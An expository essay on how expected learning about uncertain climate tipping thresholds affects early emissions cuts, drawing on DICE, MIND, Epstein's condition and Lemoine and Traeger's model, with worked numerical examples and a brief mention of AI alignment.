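# Learning Where Climate Tipping Points Lie and the Case for Acting Early, with a Comparison to AI Alignment

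## How expected learning about a threshold can change early decisions

A climate tipping point is an abrupt or irreversible change in how part of the climate system behaves, which begins when warming passes a critical level, called the threshold. The Greenland ice sheet is a common example, and Lorenz (2011), in *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, explains how it could tip. As warming melts the ice, the top of the sheet sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer and the ice melts faster. Once the sheet is thin enough, bringing temperatures back to normal no longer stops the loss.

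Nobody knows exactly where such thresholds lie. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, part of an international scientific assessment, puts the threshold for warm-water coral reefs between 1.0 and 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. Warming is now about 1.35°C, within that range. The tipping point of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, is less well known, and the assessment cannot rule out that the world has already passed it.

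Governments have to choose emissions now, but scientists may know much more about thresholds in a few decades. That prospect could be a reason to start abatement (cutting greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise be) sooner, or a reason to wait. Economists have argued over the general question since the 1970s. It also arises for artificial intelligence, if alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, becomes abruptly harder at some unknown level of capability.

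The claim that a possible threshold raises early abatement is often conflated with a claim about the effect of anticipated learning. A planner who never expects to learn anything might still cut emissions early to make crossing the threshold less likely. Anticipated learning means choosing today in the knowledge that better information will arrive and that later choices can use it. Its effect is the difference between the choices made today by two planners who hold the same beliefs, only one of whom expects new information before the next decision. Comparing a world with a threshold to a world without one cannot measure this effect.

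### What DICE computes

An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy with a simple climate model to weigh the cost of abatement against climate damage. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus first built around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, which runs in five-year steps. Labor, capital and technology produce output, and production emits carbon dioxide, which accumulates and warms the planet. Warming destroys a share of output, and abatement uses up another share. The computer then searches for the abatement path that gives the highest total welfare, which is the well-being people get from consumption, summed over all generations with less weight on later ones.

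On that best path, the world avoids 39 percent of emissions in 2050 and 84 percent in 2100, and warming reaches 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the consumption lost by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In DICE, it is $50 for a ton emitted in 2020 on the best path. This figure depends heavily on how much weight the future gets. It is $32 at a constant discount rate of 5 percent a year and $485 at 1 percent.

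The optimal carbon tax is the emissions price at which the cost of one more ton of abatement equals the damage it avoids. At a tax of $50, a firm that can avoid a ton for $40 does so, and a firm that would have to spend $60 pays the tax instead. Lemoine and Rudik (2016) point out in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* that the tax and the social cost of carbon are equal along the optimal path. On other paths they can differ. On DICE's current-policy path, the social cost is $66, because each further ton does more harm in a hotter world. Economists in this field often report results as a change in today's optimal tax, and a higher tax means more early abatement.

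Standard DICE has no sharp threshold. Damage rises smoothly with the square of warming, reaching 3.1 percent of output at 3°C and 7.0 percent at 4.5°C. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1 percent of output at 3°C for tipping points, but they spread it along the same curve and acknowledge that the curve does not reflect concerns about threshold damages. The planner in the model also knows every parameter in advance.

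For years economists dealt with that second problem by running such models many times with different parameter values and averaging the results, a method known as Monte Carlo analysis. Lemoine and Rudik show why this misses the point. In each run the planner still knows the truth; only the modeler is uncertain. The average therefore describes a world in which everyone finds out the answer just before setting policy. The alternative is a recursive model, which works out the best decision at each date from what the planner knows at that date:

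V(T) = max over e of { u(e, T) + β E[V′(T′)] }

Here T is today's temperature, e is today's emissions, and u(e, T) is well-being now. The term V′(T′) is the value of arriving in the next period at temperature T′, and β discounts that value. The expectation E is an average over all possible outcomes, given today's beliefs. Learning enters through E, since next period's planner will hold different beliefs and choose accordingly. Today's planner can anticipate this, including the possibility that today's emissions will produce information.

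### Hazard rates and two ways of learning

To add a catastrophe to a model like this, economists usually specify a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without the event is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. In *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, Narain and Fisher (2000) let the hazard rise with the amount of pollutant already in the environment, so holding the pollutant at a high level stays dangerous year after year. With an unknown temperature threshold, the hazard depends instead on how much new warming each period brings. If crossing the threshold takes effect at once, a temperature that the world has already survived carries no further risk.

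Narain and Fisher's model includes no learning. Their planner still invests more in abatement in the long run when the pollutant decays more slowly, and under certain conditions this also holds when the pollutant raises the risk of catastrophe. So danger and irreversibility alone can create a strong case for abatement in a model.

Learning comes in two forms. The first, exogenous learning, comes with time or research, such as better satellites and longer temperature records, whatever emissions path the world follows. This learning can be slow. In *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, Pindyck (2020) expects understanding to improve considerably over two decades. But he also notes that uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet grew between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In *Learning about climate change and implications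 for near-term policy*, Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008) simulated a planner who updates beliefs from observed temperatures. They found that learning takes longer when the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat is also uncertain, unless the planner uses other observations as well, such as sea level.

Learning is endogenous when it comes only as the system moves into conditions it has not met before. (Webster and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any learning that they compute inside the model.) Waiting to learn makes little sense if the information comes only from further warming, because a planner who holds the temperature down also limits what they can learn. They may find out where a threshold lies only by crossing it.

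*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial example. Its planner starts out very unsure how bad large temperature changes would be, until a random event reveals the answer. The event becomes more likely as the world warms. The best policy still includes substantial action at the outset, and in some respects the action becomes stronger after the event. Not all of the early action can be credited to learning, because the planner is also averse to uncertainty and can invest in research on green technology.

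### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so if the world emits freely and then gets bad news, it cannot take the emissions back. A planner who expects news therefore has a reason to hold emissions down until it arrives. In financial terms, low emissions keep an option open. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) states that early action gains an option value as long as there is some chance that the world will one day want to undo its past emissions and be unable to.

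Money spent on abatement is also hard to recover. A carbon capture plant has few other uses, so its owners will regret building it if the news turns out to be good. These sunk costs favor waiting. Pindyck concludes that we don't know which of the two irreversibilities dominates.

In his numerical example, whether to act early depends on how quickly emissions dissipate. A planner decides now, and again in 40 years, whether to spend 6 percent of GDP to cut emissions from 10 units to 2. Before the second decision, the planner learns whether carbon dioxide is harmless or very damaging, each equally likely. If half of today's emissions dissipate over the 40 years, early abatement reduces the expected later loss by 4.5 percent of GDP, less than the 6 percent it costs, so the planner waits. If none dissipate, the reduction is 7.5 percent and the planner acts now.

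This example illustrates irreversibility well, but it does not isolate the effect of learning. If the planner gets no news at year 40 and must make the second decision without it, the same arithmetic gives savings of about 4.5 and 7.4 percent, and the first decision is the same as it was with the news. The choice reverses because of how long carbon dioxide lasts. Showing the effect of learning requires an example in which the first decision depends on whether the planner expects news.

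### A two-period example

In a simple example, a planner chooses emissions twice. With probability 0.2, the threshold is near and the world will cross it in the second period unless the planner prevents it. With probability 0.8, the threshold is far away and there is no danger. Starting with high emissions costs nothing, while starting with low emissions costs 1 and lets the planner avoid the crossing later for a further 4.

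In Case A, crossing the threshold costs 20, and nothing can avert it after a high start. If the planner will learn nothing before the second choice, the high start has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The low start costs 1, and the planner can then either pay 4 for safety or take the gamble, which also costs 4 on average. The expected total is 5 either way, so the high start is better.

Now suppose the planner learns where the threshold is before making the second choice. After a low start, the planner incurs the further cost of 4 only if the threshold is near, so the expected cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. After a high start, the information doesn't help, and the expected cost is still 4. Expecting to learn has therefore made the planner more cautious, because the low start now has the lower expected cost.

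In Case B, crossing is worse and costs 40, but emergency action at a cost of 6 can still avert it after a high start. Without news, the low start costs 1 + 4 = 5, since risking a loss of 40 would cost 8 on average. The high start costs 6, because the planner must take the emergency action without knowing whether it is needed. The planner therefore starts low. With news, the low start again costs 1.8, but the high start costs only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the planner starts high. In this case, expecting to learn makes the planner less cautious.

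| | Low start, no news | High start, no news | Low start, news | High start, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5 | **4** | **1.8** | 4 |
| Case B | **5** | 6 | 1.8 | **1.2** |

Expected costs, with the cheaper start in bold.

Without a threshold, the planner would pick the high start in both cases. In Case B, the threshold alone changes that choice to the low start, and the prospect of learning then changes it back. In Case A, the threshold alone changes nothing, but adding the prospect of learning leads the planner to abate early. Someone who added the threshold and the learning in one step would see no change in Case B and miss two large effects that cancel each other.

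The cases differ in the cost of a high start when the news is bad, which is 20 in Case A and 6 in Case B. The break-even cost is 9, because 0.2 × 9 equals the 1.8 that a low start costs. If the planner can repair a high start for less than 9, learning favors waiting. If the cost is above 9, an informed planner starts low. Whether learning favors waiting or early action therefore depends on what the planner can still do after the news arrives and how much that costs.

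Expected learning has a weaker effect in both directions if the news might not arrive before the second choice. The planner switches to the low start in Case A only if the chance of the news arriving in time exceeds about 31 percent, and to the high start in Case B only if that chance exceeds 62.5 percent.

The example also illustrates the value of anticipation, which is economists' term for the part of the value of future information that comes from changing decisions before the information arrives. In Case A, a planner who does not expect the news starts high and has an expected cost of 4, while one who expects it has an expected cost of 1.8. The difference of 2.2 is the whole benefit of the news, so all of that benefit comes from anticipation. In Case B, a planner who does not expect the news starts low and has an expected cost of 1.8, while one who expects it has an expected cost of 1.2.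 Anticipation therefore accounts for 0.6 of the total benefit of 3.8.

### Epstein's condition

The general rule behind these cases comes from Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). In Epstein's model, a decision maker makes a first choice, sees a signal about the state of the world, and then makes a second choice. The signal arrives by itself as time passes, so the learning is exogenous. Epstein compares two versions of this problem that differ only in how informative the signal is.

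Under this rule, the effect of better information depends on how the marginal value of the first choice varies with the beliefs the decision maker will hold after the signal. The marginal value is how much a little more of the first choice adds to later prospects. Better information raises the first choice if the marginal value is a convex function of those beliefs (a curve that bends upward) and lowers it if the function is concave (a curve that bends downward). If the function is neither, better information can raise or lower the first choice, depending on what the information is.

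Better information moves later beliefs toward 0 or 1 but doesn't change their average. In the example, a belief of 0.2 becomes either 0 or 1. When beliefs are more spread out with the same average, the average height of the curve at those beliefs is higher if the curve bends upward and lower if it bends downward.

The planner in the example can choose only a low or a high start, so the marginal value becomes the advantage of the low start over the high one, before subtracting the low start's cost of 1. In Case A, that advantage is zero up to a 0.2 probability of a near threshold, then rises linearly to 16 at certainty, so the curve is convex. At a probability of 0.2, the advantage is 0 without news and averages 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 with news, which exceeds the cost. In Case B, the advantage is zero up to a probability of 0.1, rises to 2 at 0.15, and then stays at 2, so the curve is neither convex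 nor concave. At a probability of 0.2, the advantage is 2 without news, which covers the cost, but it averages only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with news, which does not.

Two of Epstein's applications resemble the two irreversibilities in climate policy. In one, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, which cannot be turned back into farms. The planner paves less when expecting better information, and emissions resemble this case. In the other, which resembles investment in abatement capital, a producer can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, but cannot cancel an order. Expecting better information again leads to a smaller early order. Because climate policy involves both irreversibilities, the theorem cannot determine whether expected learning should raise or lower early abatement until someone quantifies them.

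Irreversibility does not always produce caution, even on its own. Epstein also considers a person dividing wealth between consumption now and later, where wealth once consumed is gone. When better information about investment returns is on the way, this person saves more only if their relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike proportional gambles with their consumption, is below 1. Above 1, they save less, because better information improves the future anyway and leaves less need to provide for it. Pindyck estimates relative risk aversion for society as a whole at 2 to 5, based on financial markets and on consumption and savings data.

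Later work has made the condition easier to use. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, expected learning favors keeping options open if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. Case A meets this condition because the news is worth 3.2 after a low start and nothing after a high one. Case B does not meet it because the news is worth 3.2 after a low start and 4.8 after a high one. The news is worth more after a high start in Case B because it lets the planner avoid a bigger unnecessary expense.

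Whether the climate is closer to Case A or Case B depends on physics and politics as much as economics. Inertia, the delay between an action and its full effect, brings it closer to Case A. Pindyck puts the lag between a rise in carbon dioxide and the warming it causes at roughly 10 to 40 years, so past emissions will still cause some further warming after bad news arrives. Global Tipping Points (2025) takes the Case A view, warning that anyone who waits for certainty that the world has crossed a tipping point will act too late.

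Expecting to learn about smooth uncertainties, such as how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, tends to change early policy little. Lorenz found that threshold damages can be different, using an integrated assessment model called MIND. If information about the threshold was expected to arrive within a narrow window of time, the best policy was to cut emissions far more in the near term, to keep the option of staying below the threshold. Outside that window, expecting to learn hardly mattered. When Lorenz made it harder to reduce emissions quickly, as political or social barriers might, the window moved closer to the present and became considerably wider.

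## Atlantic circulation collapse: models with and without future learning

An economist can measure the effect of expected learning by solving the same model twice, once with information about the threshold arriving at a future date and once without, and comparing emissions before that date. Much of this work uses a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation as its example.

### A threshold that depends on climate sensitivity

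Differences in water density drive the circulation. Warm, salty surface water flows toward the North Atlantic, loses heat to the air and becomes dense enough to sink. A warmer atmosphere heats the surface water and brings more fresh water to the region. Both changes make the water less dense. If too little of it sinks, the circulation collapses. Northwestern Europe could then cool severely while the planet as a whole kept warming.

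Keller, Tan and colleagues (1999), in *Preserving the Ocean Circulation*, turned this into a threshold. They used results from an ocean model to estimate the greenhouse gas concentration beyond which the circulation collapses, then solved the economic model DICE for the best emissions path that stays below it. The threshold depends on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It is 776 parts per million at a sensitivity of 3.5°C and 665 at 4°C, counting all greenhouse gases as their equivalent in carbon dioxide. Their estimate of climate sensitivity had a standard deviation of 1.1°C, so a planner who doesn't know the sensitivity cannot place the threshold to within 100 parts per million.

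The circulation also collapses at a lower concentration when greenhouse gases build up quickly, because the deep ocean cannot draw heat down fast enough and the surface water warms more. In the run with a sensitivity of 3.5°C, a slightly slower build-up allowed concentrations to settle at about 840 parts per million, well above the limit of 776 at the original pace. Slower emissions therefore raise the limit somewhat, as well as delaying when concentrations reach it.

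The 1999 planner knows where the threshold is and learns nothing. Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, added uncertainty about both the damage from a collapse and the carbon dioxide level that sets it off. Since that level depends on climate sensitivity, anyone who learns the sensitivity also learns something about where the threshold lies. They found that large emission cuts may be worthwhile to avoid or delay a collapse even if it does little damage, and that this can remain true when the planner expects to learn more. When the planner knows all the parameters, a loss of less than 2 percent of world output is enough to make avoiding the collapse the best policy, according to McInerney and Keller (2005), in *What are reliable climate change strategies in the face of uncertain climate thresholds?*

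This result shows that the case for early cuts can hold even when the planner expects to learn more later, but not that expecting to learn strengthens the case. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, attribute the early cuts in the 2004 model to slow learning about climate sensitivity combined with an uncertain threshold, which together create a danger of crossing the threshold by accident. On that reading, the planner cuts early partly because useful information will take so long to arrive, which makes this planner much like one who expects to learn nothing.

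### Why uncertainty about the threshold can reduce abatement

Keller and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the threshold and the damage from crossing it can lower the best level of near-term abatement. This seems odd because people usually take more care when they don't know where a danger lies. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen.

Suppose that concentrations will peak at 800 parts per million if nobody acts, that keeping the peak just below 700 costs 1, and that a collapse costs 1.5. If the planner knows that the threshold is at 700, keeping below it is worth the money. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at 500, 700 or 900. The average is still 700, but keeping below 700 prevents a collapse only if the threshold is at 700. If it is at 500, the collapse happens anyway, because nobody can afford to stay that low. If it is at 900, there is no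 collapse even if nobody acts. The expected saving is therefore a third of 1.5, or 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so the planner does nothing.

McInerney and Keller saw the same pattern when they ran DICE with four uncertain quantities: climate sensitivity, population growth, the carbon intensity of the economy, and the damage from a collapse, which ranged from 0 to 3 percent of world output. With each quantity fixed at its average, the best policy raised abatement steeply, to about 60 percent in 2155, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With seven possible values for each, or 2,401 combinations, abatement rose to only about 30 percent over the same period.

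With no abatement, the chance of a collapse within 150 years was more than one in three, and the best policy barely changed it. Reducing the chance to one in ten required about 80 percent abatement within 60 years. The best policy in a model can therefore include little extra abatement even when the model contains a dangerous threshold. McInerney and Keller warn that earlier studies, including the 2004 one, used far fewer combinations and that some of their conclusions may need to be re-examined.

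Their planner never learns, so it has to choose one policy for all 2,401 combinations. With news, it could adjust the policy to what it learned. In the invented example, a planner who learns the threshold before concentrations get near 700 can spend the 1 only in the middle case, for an expected gain of 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. If the planner can use the news only by making some cuts before it arrives, those cuts are worth up to 0.17. A planner who expects no news would not make them. Nor is there any reason to make them if the news will come early enough to be useful without them.

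### How Lorenz and co-authors set up the comparison

*Anticipating Climate Threshold Damages*, by Lorenz, Matthias Schmidt, Elmar Kriegler and Hermann Held, examines how this depends on when the news arrives. The paper is a chapter of Lorenz's 2011 thesis. Its model, MIND, resembles DICE but has an energy sector. The planner divides investment among fossil energy, renewable energy, research into efficiency and the rest of the economy, and renewable energy becomes cheaper as the world installs more of it.

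The planner knows the temperature at which the threshold lies but not how much harm crossing it will do. Crossing it either does no harm or removes a fixed share of output, and the loss continues even if temperatures later fall. The expected loss is always 1.5 percent of output, in line with an estimate for a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, so a 10 percent loss has a probability of about 15 percent and a 20 percent loss about 7.5 percent. The planner learns for certain, on a date fixed in advance, whether crossing the threshold causes the loss. Lorenz and co-authors solved the model for learning dates from 2010 to 2080, at five-year intervals, and compared each result with the policy of a planner who never learns.

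They wanted to know how much welfare the planner gains by preparing for the news, as well as how much early emissions change. Let x* be the best early policy for a planner who expects news, and x′ the best early policy for one who does not. W is expected welfare, given the early policy and whether news arrives:

Value of information = W(x*, news) − W(x′, no news)

Value of anticipation = W(x*, news) − W(x′, news)

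Both planners in the second line receive the news, but only one expected to. Dividing the value of anticipation by the value of information gives the share of the benefit that depends on acting early. Lorenz and co-authors express welfare gains as a permanent percentage increase in consumption.

### News about smooth uncertainties

The first version of the model had no threshold, and the planner could learn about climate sensitivity, how steeply ordinary damage rises with temperature, or both. This information was often valuable, but preparing for it added almost no further value.

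| What the planner learns | News in 2030 | News in 2050 | News in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 0.006 (0.004%) | 0.004 (0.15%) | 0.002 (0.20%) |
| Smooth damage | 0.09 (0.29%) | 0.06 (0.53%) | 0.03 (1.77%) |
| Both | 0.45 (0.022%) | 0.33 (0.112%) | 0.22 (0.287%) |

Value of information as a percentage of consumption, with the share due to anticipation in brackets.

For comparison, climate policy in this model is worth a total of 0.12 to 0.14 percent of consumption when only one of the two quantities is uncertain. Learning both by 2030 adds several times what climate policy is worth without learning. Yet the share due to anticipation is always below 2 percent, because the planner can adjust policy after the news at little extra cost. These runs represent each uncertain quantity by only a few values, so the same doubt about coarse sampling applies, although Lorenz and co-authors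 note that several other models also found small effects on early policy.

Kelly and Tan found a much larger effect from learning about climate sensitivity, in the opposite direction. Their planner starts with a small but serious chance that the sensitivity is very high, and updates that belief each year from observed temperatures. Without learning, the planner's initial emissions are 38 percent lower than if the sensitivity were known. With learning, they are only 19 percent lower, so the prospect of learning removes about half of the extra caution. Uncertainty adds $22.94 a ton to the carbon tax without learning and $8.84 with it.

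Learning has this effect because the planner can rule out extreme values of climate sensitivity long before finding the exact one. Ordinary temperatures are evidence against a very high sensitivity, and in about 17 years the planner can expect to reject with 99.9 percent confidence values more than 1.5°C above the initial estimate. Estimating the sensitivity precisely takes 50 to 100 years, but by then the remaining uncertainty hardly affects policy.

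The two results can be reconciled, because learning can remove extra caution only if uncertainty has produced some. Lorenz's thesis explains that in standard models such as MIND, uncertainty about climate sensitivity barely changes the best policy, so the prospect of resolving it has little effect either. Kelly and Tan's planner, by contrast, begins with a large precautionary cut in emissions, which learning can reduce. Kelly and Tan describe a dispute over whether the world can safely rely on later corrections. Martin Weitzman argued that the climate responds too slowly for learning to matter much to near-term policy, while William Nordhaus argued that severe warming would be detectable in the data within 50 years, leaving time to reduce greenhouse gas concentrations. Kelly and Tan side mostly with Nordhaus, but their model has no irreversible threshold, and they caution that learning may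 work differently for a danger such as an Atlantic collapse.

*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006), an earlier review, reported a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing emission cuts. Kelly and Tan's numbers are compatible with that, since their planner still starts with emissions well below the certainty level. But the numbers do not fit the stronger view that expecting to learn is itself a reason to cut more.

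### The anticipation window

When MIND includes an irreversible threshold, it matters a great deal when the planner learns how severe the damage from crossing would be. For a threshold at 2 to 2.3°C, a planner who never learns this chooses to cross, because avoiding the threshold costs more than the expected damage. A planner who knew that the damage would be severe would avoid crossing, so learning this in time can change the decision.

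If the news comes early, the planner can wait for it, because there will still be time to cut emissions and stay below the threshold at moderate cost if the news is bad. The news is more likely to be good, in which case early cuts would have been wasted. The planner therefore emits slightly more before the news than a planner who never learns.

A later learning date leaves the planner less time to react. The cost of abatement rises faster than the amount, so cutting emissions in a rush is much more expensive than spreading the cuts out. From some learning date onward, the planner does better to emit much less beforehand. For slightly later dates, no cut made after the news, however large, could keep the world below the threshold without those early cuts. Lorenz and co-authors call this range of dates the anticipation window. Within it, anticipating the news can account for about 95 percent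 of its value.

If the news comes later still, the planner gives up on avoiding the threshold, because keeping that option open would mean holding emissions down for decades when crossing will probably turn out to be harmless. Emissions before the news go back up to slightly above those of the planner who never learns, and the world crosses the threshold whatever the news is. Preparing for the news is then worth almost nothing, but the news itself still has some value because a planner who learns that the damage is severe can change how much the economy saves.

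Klaus Keller has compared warning of a circulation collapse to warning a canoeist of a waterfall ahead, according to Innovations Report's *Will North Atlantic threshold response to ocean changes be enough?* The warning can help only if it comes before the canoe reaches the edge. In MIND, a planner who knows that the warning will come too late doesn't cut emissions in anticipation of it.

The switch at the end of the window is abrupt. At one learning date, the planner is indifferent between cutting early to keep the threshold avoidable and emitting freely and accepting the crossing. The two-period example has a similar switching point. In Case A, the low start costs 1, but if holding emissions down for longer raised that cost above 3.2, the informed planner would return to the high start. Near such a point, the planner may make the largest early cuts for the smallest gain. Lorenz and colleagues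 found that the biggest change in emissions generally does not bring the biggest gain in welfare, so a large change in the recommended policy is poor evidence of a large gain.

In the standard runs, the window lasts at most a decade and closes around the early 2040s. The model's five-year steps do not allow more exact estimates. The dates assume a planner who has followed the best policy since 2010 and can change emissions quickly, so they are not forecasts for the real world.

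### What moves the window

The threshold's temperature can reverse the result. When Lorenz and colleagues raised it to 2.75°C, avoiding the threshold became cheap enough that the planner did so even without expecting news. Expecting news then led the planner to emit more beforehand, as in Case B, because news that the threshold is harmless would allow the world to stop avoiding it. At 2 to 2.3°C, the result matches Case A, but only if the news arrives within the window.

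The paper concludes that anticipating uncertain thresholds can be an important argument for lower emissions but not for higher ones. This fits the size of the gains, which are generally considerably larger when anticipation lowers emissions, but it is too strong as a claim about direction. In the runs at 2.75°C, anticipation raises emissions and still accounts for an important share of the information's total value, though that total is smaller.

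A higher threshold temperature also moves the window later, because the world takes longer to reach it. If crossing the threshold would do more harm, both the news about it and preparation for that news are more valuable. If crossing it would do less harm, the window moves slightly earlier, because the planner will spend less to keep the option of avoiding it.

How quickly the planner can change emissions has the strongest effect on the window. In the standard model, emissions can change very quickly. Lorenz and co-authors limited the change to 5 percent and then 2 percent a year, to represent political and social obstacles that the model leaves out. The window moved earlier and widened, because the planner had to start preparing for news that a more flexible planner could have waited for. But when emissions could change by less than 1 percent a year, the value of anticipation disappeared,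 because the planner could no longer avoid the threshold.

Capping renewable energy at its business-as-usual level had a similar result. The value of anticipation vanished because early cuts through lower energy use or greater efficiency cost too much. Early preparation is worthwhile only when cuts are neither so easy that the planner can leave them until after the news nor so hard that they achieve too little to be worth making. Governments that think they can decarbonize quickly in an emergency have less reason to prepare, so the case for early caution depends partly on a judgment about how fast societies can act under pressure.

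Weitzman also argued that if catastrophic warming has a small but persistent probability, a planner might in theory give up nearly all of the world's output to reduce it. Myles Allen and David Frame objected, in an informal discussion that Lorenz reports, that people could change course once they saw the catastrophe coming. Lorenz replies that this works only if the damage is reversible or the news arrives before the anticipation window opens. Inside the window, people have to start changing course before they know whether they need to.

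### Learning about damage is not learning about location

The planner in MIND knows from the start where the threshold is and later learns how much damage crossing it would do. This limits the model's use for studying thresholds whose location is unknown. A planner who knows the location can approach the threshold and stop, and crosses only on purpose. If the location were unknown, the planner could cross by accident while waiting to learn about the damage. Only emissions low enough to halt warming completely would be certain to keep open the option of avoiding the threshold.

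This could strengthen the case for early cuts or weaken it. The danger of crossing the threshold by accident gives the planner another reason to keep temperatures down before learning more. But the same cuts reduce the risk less when they may be too small to avoid a low threshold or unnecessary to avoid a high one, as in the 2004 model and in McInerney and Keller's runs. The narrow window, with its sharp start and end, may also depend on knowing where the threshold is. With a range of possible thresholds, each would have its own window, and the planner would have to weigh them all.

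Another limitation is that the learning in MIND is exogenous. Lorenz suggests that endogenous learning might tie early decisions more closely to future information, but thought in 2011 that including it in a large model would take too much computing.

The planner also knows decades in advance when the news will arrive, and that it will be complete and correct. Real research programs have no such timetable. If the window lasts ten years or less and the planner is unsure of the date by twenty years, the news could come before, during or after the window. Each case calls for different early emissions, so the adjustments would partly cancel out, and the best policy would probably change less than it does when the date is known to fall inside the window.

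### Learning the carbon budget late

Lorenz and co-authors let the planner decide whether avoiding the threshold is worth the cost. Governments have instead agreed on a limit to warming, and much of their uncertainty is about the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it passes that limit. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, a World Bank working paper by Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024), calculates the cheapest investment plan when the planner learns the size of the budget only after a delay. It includes adjustment costs, which make a rapid move away from fossil fuels more expensive, for example because skilled workers are scarce.

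Late learning makes the policy more expensive and shifts investment in abatement toward the early years. Investment tends to start high and fall, rather than build to a peak and then decline. This shift is especially strong in sectors such as heavy industry, where emissions are hard to cut. The published version, *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate* (Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, 2025), keeps the main findings about higher costs and earlier investment.

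Bauer and colleagues trace all these effects to the carbon price. If the planner learns late that the budget is small, the price becomes very high, so the planner invests early to avoid this. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is either 500 or 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide, that the world emits 40 billion tons a year, and that it will learn which budget is correct in ten years. If emissions stay at 40 until then, the world will have used 400 billion tons. Under the smaller budget, 100 billion tons will remain, and a steady decline from 40 to zero can take only five years. If emissions instead fall steadily from 40 to 20 over the first ten years, the world will have used 300 billion tons. The smaller budget will then have 200 billion tons left, and a steady decline from 20 to zero can take twenty years.

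Bauer and colleagues measure early investment against a policy made with full knowledge of the budget from the start, whereas MIND's runs compare a planner who will learn with one who never will. Bauer and colleagues' comparison therefore gives the combined effect of being uncertain now and learning later. It supports early investment when learning will be slow, but it does not establish that the prospect of learning causes that investment. Faster learning would bring the planner closer to full knowledge and so reduce the reason for investing early.

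A fixed limit on warming can also exaggerate the effect of learning. Lorenz and co-authors discuss earlier work by Webster and others, in which expecting to learn about climate sensitivity led to much stronger early emissions cuts under a strict target. They attribute that result to the assumption that the world must meet the target with certainty, whatever it learns and whatever the cost. Under this assumption, bad news that arrives late can require almost unlimited spending, so the planner spends heavily in advance to avoid that. If governments would accept a slightly higher temperature once the cost became extreme, the highest carbon prices would never occur, and there would be less reason to invest early.

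## Lemoine and Traeger: a temperature threshold found only by warming

In MIND, the planner knows where the threshold is and learns on a set date how much damage crossing it would cause, whatever the world emits. In a model by the economists Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, the planner instead knows what tipping would do but not which temperature triggers it, and can find out whether a temperature is safe only by warming the world to it. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) presents the published version of the model, and a working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), sets out the equations.

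Before Lemoine and Traeger, resource economists had long studied catastrophes that strike when pollution passes an unknown level. In a 1996 model by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel, the planner treats any level the world has reached without disaster as safe. Earlier models usually fixed the loss in advance. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, crossing the threshold changes how the climate works, so the loss depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the air at the time and on how the planner responds.

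### The world before and after tipping

The model is a recursive version of DICE with two value functions. V1 is the value of the future once the climate has tipped, and V0 is its value while the climate has not. Leaving out investment and the small random swings in yearly temperature, they are:

V1(T) = max over e of { u(e, T) + β V1(T′) }

V0(T) = max over e of { u(e, T) + β [ (1 − h) V0(T′) + h V1(T′) ] }

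The symbols are the same as in the earlier recursive equation, with h added for the hazard rate. The planner is still in the old climate next year with probability 1 − h and in the new one with probability h. Tipping is permanent, so V1 does not depend on V0, and the computer can solve for V1 first.

Each run includes one of two kinds of tipping point, and the planner knows which. The first strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, raising climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. Methane escaping from permafrost or the loss of ice sheets that reflect sunlight could do this. The second weakens carbon sinks (the oceans, soils and forests that absorb carbon dioxide), cutting the flow of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75 percent.

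V1 already includes the planner's best response to tipping, much as the emergency cost did in the two-period example. If abatement after tipping can contain most of the harm, V1 is close to V0, and the planner has little reason for extra caution beforehand.

### The risk in the next tenth of a degree

At the start, in 2005, the world has warmed by 0.73°C since 1900. The planner believes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between that temperature and 4.27°C, so its expected location is 2.5°C. As the world warms without tipping, the planner rules out the temperatures it has passed through and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. While the temperature is rising toward 4.27°C, the hazard rate is therefore:

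h = (T′ − T) / (4.27 − T)

If the temperature holds steady or falls, h is zero.

Warming from 1.0 to 1.1°C covers 0.1 of the 3.27 degrees in which the threshold could still lie, so the risk of crossing it is 3.1 percent. Warming from 3.0 to 3.1°C covers 0.1 of only 1.27 degrees, so the risk is 7.9 percent. The risk rises with each step that doesn't cross the threshold, because the planner is sure that the threshold lies below 4.27°C and the range left for it shrinks. With an upper limit of 9°C, the two risks would be only 1.3 and 1.7 percent.

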